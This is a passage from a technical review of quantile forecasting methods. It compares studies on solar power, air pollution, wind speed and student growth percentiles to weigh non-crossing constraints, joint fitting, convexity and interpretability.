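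These percentages depend on the assumed charges and on a deliberately extreme pattern of errors, so they don't apply to real shops. A threefold difference in stability also had a fairly small effect on profit. The newsvendor could avoid this effect by placing the whole order one period ahead, when the two forecasters are equally good and no revision follows. But late orders cost more, and waiting reduced profit by 7% at the higher price and 18% at the lower one, even compared with revising orders based on the unstable forecasts.

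## What comparisons show about flexibility, interpretability and convex fitting

A method that keeps quantiles in order usually also differs in other ways from the methods it is compared with. It may share information across quantile levels, restrict the shape of the distribution or use a better network, and any of these can improve its score. Few studies isolate the effect of the ordering by comparing models that are otherwise alike.

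### Solar power in Hungary

*Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a comparison. They forecast the next day's output of seven solar plants in 15-minute steps. They converted 51 runs of a weather model into power forecasts and used seven methods to turn these into 51 quantiles. They fitted the methods on about 70,000 daytime observations per plant from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023. The table gives the average CRPS and the part of it due to miscalibration, both as percentages of mean daytime output. The censored normal is a normal distribution with any probability below zero or above the plant's capacity moved to those limits.

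| Method | CRPS | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary quantile head | 18.18 | 0.44 |
| Network, Bernstein polynomials | 18.19 | 0.83 |
| Network, non-crossing layer | 18.20 | 0.47 |
| Network, censored normal | 18.58 | 1.97 |
| Separate linear regressions | 18.65 | 0.46 |
| Censored normal, simple formula | 18.95 | 1.66 |
| Censored normal, boosted | 18.96 | 1.53 |
| Unprocessed weather runs | 21.33 | 7.63 |

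The non-crossing network adds a layer to the ordinary one to keep its outputs in order, but this brought no improvement. Mayer and colleagues don't report how often the ordinary network's quantiles crossed, and their score would not have penalized crossing. They compute the CRPS as if the 51 quantiles were 51 equally likely outcomes, which gives the same result in any order, so the ordinary network got the score it would have had after sorting. The comparison therefore shows that, with this much data, building the order into the network was no better than sorting the ordinary network's outputs afterward.

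The larger differences have other causes. The ordinary network's CRPS was 2.5% lower than that of the separate linear regressions, which can't represent curved relationships, and 2.2% lower than that of the network with a censored normal distribution. On mornings with a clear-sky forecast, the normal models gave narrow intervals, while the quantile methods left some probability for much lower output. But Mayer and colleagues tuned the quantile networks in 100 trials per plant and used a fixed design for the normal network, so tuning may explain part of the 2.2% difference. They expect constraints to be more useful with less data.

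### Separate and shared trees

*Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (Yao and Franklin, 2026) compares separate and joint fits with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the total of the earlier ones. In a separate fit, every quantile level has its own trees. A joint fit uses multi-output trees, which choose their splits by the loss summed over all levels and hold one correction per level in each leaf. The quantiles can still cross because the corrections add up over many trees.

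The data are daily concentrations of fine particles in the air at 53 sites in northern California in 2018, a year of severe wildfires. Yao and Franklin predicted nine quantiles at each site with a model fitted to the other 52. XGBoost uses the second derivative of the loss, which is zero almost everywhere for the pinball loss, so they also tried smooth approximations of that loss. In the table, a larger smoothing number means a rounder loss, and crossing is the share of observations with at least one neighbouring pair of quantiles in the wrong order.

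| Loss | CRPS, separate | Crossing, separate | CRPS, joint | Crossing, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball (default) | 1.33 | 36% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Arctan, 0.1 | 1.20 | 29% | 1.20 | 2% |
| Laplace, 0.1 | 1.82 | 75% | 2.03 | 45% |
| Laplace, 0.5 | 1.42 | 3% | 1.41 | 0% |
| Arctan, 1.0 | 2.85 | 1% | 2.85 | 0% |

The CRPS here is computed from the pinball loss at each quantile level, so crossing worsens a forecast's score. But with the lightly smoothed arctan loss, joint fitting removed nearly all the crossing and left the CRPS unchanged to two decimals, so most of the crossings must have been small. With the lightly smoothed Laplace loss, joint fitting made crossing rarer but worsened the CRPS.

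The fit with the best CRPS in the study had crossing quantiles for 22% of observations, while a fit with one of the worst scores had no crossing. Heavy smoothing pushes the outer quantiles far apart, so they seldom cross. In a simulated version of the data, the most heavily smoothed arctan loss gave 90% intervals that contained nearly every outcome and were on average 1.43 times as wide as the range of the data.

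With the default loss, joint fitting lowered the CRPS by 11% on the real data but made almost no difference on the simulated data (2.72 against 2.71). The two versions search for splits with different algorithms, so shared trees may not explain all of the 11%. Yao and Franklin add that separate models can fit each quantile level better, and that shared trees do badly when the outputs behave very differently.

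Other boosting algorithms produce crossing quantiles less often. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (2026) fits 20 quantile levels to a simulated dataset without any crossing, while crossing affects more than half of XGBoost's quantiles on the same data. Given Yao and Franklin's results, a lower crossing rate is weak evidence of a more accurate forecast.

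### One network with and without the constraint

*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct test of keeping quantiles in order. It compares lattice networks, the interpolated tables that Erdmann and colleagues later used for solar irradiance, with and without a constraint that stops the output from decreasing as the quantile level rises. The next table gives the mean squared distance from the true quantile curves in four simulations, averaged over 100 repeats. Crossing is the share of test inputs at which any of 99 quantiles were out of order.

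| Simulation | Inputs | Observations | Error, constrained | Error, unconstrained | Crossing, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1 | 250 | 3.51 | 4.41 | 8% |
| Michalewicz | 1 | 250 | 0.219 | 0.265 | 20% |
| Griewank | 2 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 11% |
| Ackley | 9 | 10,000 | 206 | 455 | 0% |

The constraint reduced the error by between 17% and 55%. The largest reduction was in the Ackley simulation, where the unconstrained network's quantiles did not cross, so the constraint can't have helped there by repairing crossed forecasts. It may have acted as shrinkage, as it does in linear models. Narayan and colleagues also tuned each version's settings separately, which could account for some of the difference. In the sine simulation, an ordinary neural network's quantiles crossed at 38% of the test inputs, yet its error of 3.53 was almost the same as the constrained lattice's.

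The gains were smaller on real data. The constraint lowered the average pinball loss by 2.1% for air pollution in Beijing, 0.1% for driving times, 1.0% for wine ratings and 3.4% for how long puzzle club members keep a borrowed puzzle. The puzzle data had the fewest training examples, 936. The gain for air pollution was within the reported margin of error.

Narayan and colleagues did not include a version with sorted quantiles, which would have recovered part of the gain with almost no extra computation. A stronger baseline would also account for the sorting during training, as *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) does with a sorting step that has usable gradients.

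Constraints on the inputs helped more than the constraint on the quantile level. Requiring that predicted wine ratings never fall as the price rises lowered the loss by a further 1.3%. For the puzzles, requiring that a longer past loan never shorten the predicted loan lowered the loss by 7.2%.

### When joint fitting helps and when it hurts

Joint fitting reduces noise, but a wrong shape introduces an error that more data can't remove. Suppose the outcome follows the standard logistic distribution, whose 0.95-quantile is 2.94. One forecaster uses the sample quantile. Another fits a normal distribution by minimizing the CRPS and reads the quantile from it. Large-sample formulas give these typical errors:

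| Observations | Sample quantile | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The normal shape is slightly wrong, but it gives the better estimate up to about 600 observations. At level 0.99, where the two shapes differ more, it is better only up to about 200 observations.

Narayan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network. They estimated the median in the sine simulation under three kinds of noise, training the network either almost entirely on the median or evenly on all quantile levels.

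| Noise | Observations | Error, median only | Error, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, symmetric | 100 | 0.633 | 0.456 |
| Mild, symmetric | 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| Strong, symmetric | 100 | 7.57 | 6.97 |
| Strong, symmetric | 1,000 | 1.28 | 4.33 |
| Strong, skewed | 100 | 2.56 | 3.80 |
| Strong, skewed | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

With mild noise, training on all levels helped, especially in the small sample. With strong symmetric noise, it was slightly better with 100 observations but more than three times worse with 1,000. With skewed noise, training on all levels was worse at both sample sizes, because the network could not fit the erratic tail and its errors there affected the median.

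On the real data, training on all levels rather than only the level being tested lowered the loss at the median by 2.8% for the puzzles. It raised the loss at level 0.9 by 3.0% for the wine ratings, which had about 85,000 training examples, and at level 0.99 by 9.1% for air pollution, which had about 250,000. As a compromise, Narayan and colleagues trained a separate model for each level while also sampling some nearby levels, which was about as accurate as training on the single level, or more accurate.

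The source of the benefit is clearer in linear models. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* treats the slopes at each quantile level as the slopes at the level below plus a random change, and estimates the typical size of these changes from the data. In five simulated designs with 300 observations, sorting the quantiles into increasing order would have moved 67% to 75% of those from separate Bayesian regressions without shrinkage, but fewer than 1.5% of those from the joint method.

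Where the slopes hardly varied across quantile levels, one version of the joint method was clearly more accurate than the constrained regressions of Bondell and colleagues. Those regressions already keep the quantiles in order, so the extra accuracy must come from stronger shrinkage. A model with parallel lines also did well in these designs. In another design, where some inputs affected only the top and bottom tenths of the distribution, separate fits could have lower average errors than the joint method. But the separate fits with low errors shrank the real tail effects towards zero, while the joint method recovered them with more noise.

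### Wind speed with little data

A flexible method may need so many observations that the forecaster has to pool data from different places. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) corrected wind-speed forecasts from two systems of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one based on physics and one on machine learning. The forecasts covered 9,246 weather stations and extended up to 15 days ahead. They fitted each model using only the previous 60 days.

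Kocsis and Baran's parametric method uses a normal distribution truncated at zero. It has four parameters, so they could fit it to each station separately. Their quantile regression fits 50 quantile levels, with splines of the original forecasts as inputs and constraints that keep the quantiles from crossing. It has many more coefficients, so they sorted the stations into 100 groups and fitted one model per group.

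Over a 79-day test period, the parametric method had the lower CRPS up to seven days ahead, though the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression was better calibrated, and its 0.05-quantile had a significantly lower pinball loss at every forecast horizon. Kocsis and Baran suggest that local fitting explains the parametric method's advantage. The study doesn't include a quantile regression without the ordering constraints, so it can't show what they contributed.

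The parametric fit also sometimes failed when the 60 days included very strong winds, returning a huge negative location and a huge scale. Kocsis and Baran had to add a penalty to prevent this. A normal distribution with such parameters is nearly exponential once its negative part is removed, so the fit was probably approximating a longer upper tail than this family usually has.

### Student growth percentiles

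Crossing is a practical problem when an institution publishes results for individuals. US school systems use growth percentiles to compare each pupil's score with those of pupils with similar earlier scores. Chang, who works for Arizona's education department, applied constrained regression to data on more than 70,000 pupils and reports "near-zero" crossing and high agreement with separate fits after sorting. Chang doesn't give exact crossing rates for the two methods on these data or accuracy scores for held-out pupils, so the results don't show which method's percentiles are more accurate.

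Crossing need not affect the percentiles. If a school system counts how many of the 100 predicted quantiles lie at or below a pupil's score, sorting the quantiles doesn't change the count. Errors in the quantiles do change the percentiles. In Chang's simulation, the true standard deviation was between 10 and 15 points, so the constrained fit's average error of 3.56 points moves a pupil near the median by about 11 percentile points. With sorting, the shift is about 4 percentile points.

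For one pupil, the test's measurement error matters more than an error in a quantile curve, as Chang argues. But measurement errors largely cancel in a school's average, whereas an error in the curve affects all pupils with similar earlier scores in the same direction.

### The trade-offs between methods

The comparisons don't favour one method throughout, because each method gives up something different.

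| Method | Shapes allowed | Readable effects | Convex fit | Order of quantiles | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | No shape assumed across levels | One slope per input and level | Yes | Not guaranteed | Chosen levels |
| Constrained regressions | Any ordered set of the chosen curves | One slope per input and level | Yes | Guaranteed where the constraints apply | Chosen levels |
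| Basis-function models | Weighted sums of the chosen functions | One weight function per basis function | Yes, if the basis is fixed | Guaranteed within the splines' domain | All |
| Parametric distribution regression | One family | One effect per parameter | Usually not | Guaranteed | All |
| Density mixtures | Skewed or with several peaks | Effects on each component, hard to combine | No | Guaranteed | All, by numerical search |
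| Neural quantile functions | Almost any | None directly | No | Guaranteed only by some designs | Chosen levels or all |

Linear regressions have slopes that are easy to interpret, but regressions on many spline terms don't. For neural networks, only the network's design or sorting can guarantee that the predicted quantiles are in the right order. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) sorts the quantiles rather than adding constraints to the training loss, because such constraints slow down training and don't guarantee the order for every input.

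### A shape that the signs exclude

With a small basis, requiring nonnegative weights can rule out the true distribution. Suppose electricity demand is usually very close to 900 MWh and occasionally far from it, with the quantile function

950 + 50z(p) − 100p.

This function never decreases, because the slope of z(p) is always above 2.5. Its upper quartile is 9 MWh above the median, and its 0.99-quantile is 67 MWh above. If the basis functions are z(p) and p, the model can't use the weight of −100. The best fit by CRPS sets that weight to zero, which leaves a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 17 MWh and a 0.99-quantile only 39 MWh above the median.

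A different basis solves the problem. The function z(p) − 2.5p is also nondecreasing, and with it the true quantile function becomes

950 + 50[z(p) − 2.5p] + 25p,

in which both weights are positive. The forecaster could also keep the old basis and require only that the weight on p be at least −2.5 times the weight on z(p). This is a linear inequality, so the problem stays convex. Either way, the forecaster has to suspect that the demand distribution is more sharply peaked than a normal one.

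### Flexible splines and readable effects

In the simplest electricity model, an extra degree raises the median by 20 MWh and the standard deviation by 3 MWh at every temperature. If the forecaster adds the time of day and uses products of B-splines, with ten for each input, every weight function has 100 coefficients. The effect of an extra degree then depends on the temperature, the hour and the quantile level, and the forecaster has to plot the effect to understand it.

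A model that adds a spline for temperature to a spline for the hour needs only 20 coefficients and gives one curve per input. But it can't let the effect of temperature vary with the hour. If an extra degree raised median demand by 20 MWh at 5 p.m. and by 4 MWh at 3 a.m., the model would be wrong at one or both of those times.

Narayan and colleagues describe a compromise that learns the shape of the distribution from the data but keeps it simple. If a lattice has only two entries for the quantile level, its forecast is

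Q(p|x) = f₀(x) + c(p)[f₁(x) − f₀(x)],

where f₀ and f₁ are the lowest and highest quantiles, and c(p) is a learned curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is a basis-function model with one basis function, which the network learns. The inputs can shift and stretch the distribution but can't otherwise change its shape. A third entry would let them stretch one side more than the other. Since the model multiplies one learned function by another, fitting it is no longer a convex problem.

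### What a global optimum guarantees

The global optimum gives the best coefficients for the chosen model and data, even if the model is poor. In the solar study, each separate linear regression was a convex problem, so a solver could be guaranteed to find its global optimum. The neural networks had no such guarantee, but their forecasts were better because the relationship was not linear.

Keeping the quantiles in order doesn't protect against a wrong model either. Narayan and colleagues checked the coverage of an ordered lattice network in 12 regions around Beijing at three quantile levels. In the worst of the 36 cases, the share of outcomes below the forecast differed from the quantile level by 18.6 percentage points. Adding constraints on each region's coverage during training reduced the worst coverage error on the test data only to 17.0 points and raised the average pinball loss by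 1.5%.

Convexity makes bad forecasts easier to diagnose, because the forecaster can rule out a local minimum that is not global and look for the problem in the model or the data. With a neural network, the training may also be the cause, as it probably was in one of the two electricity experiments with the spline head.
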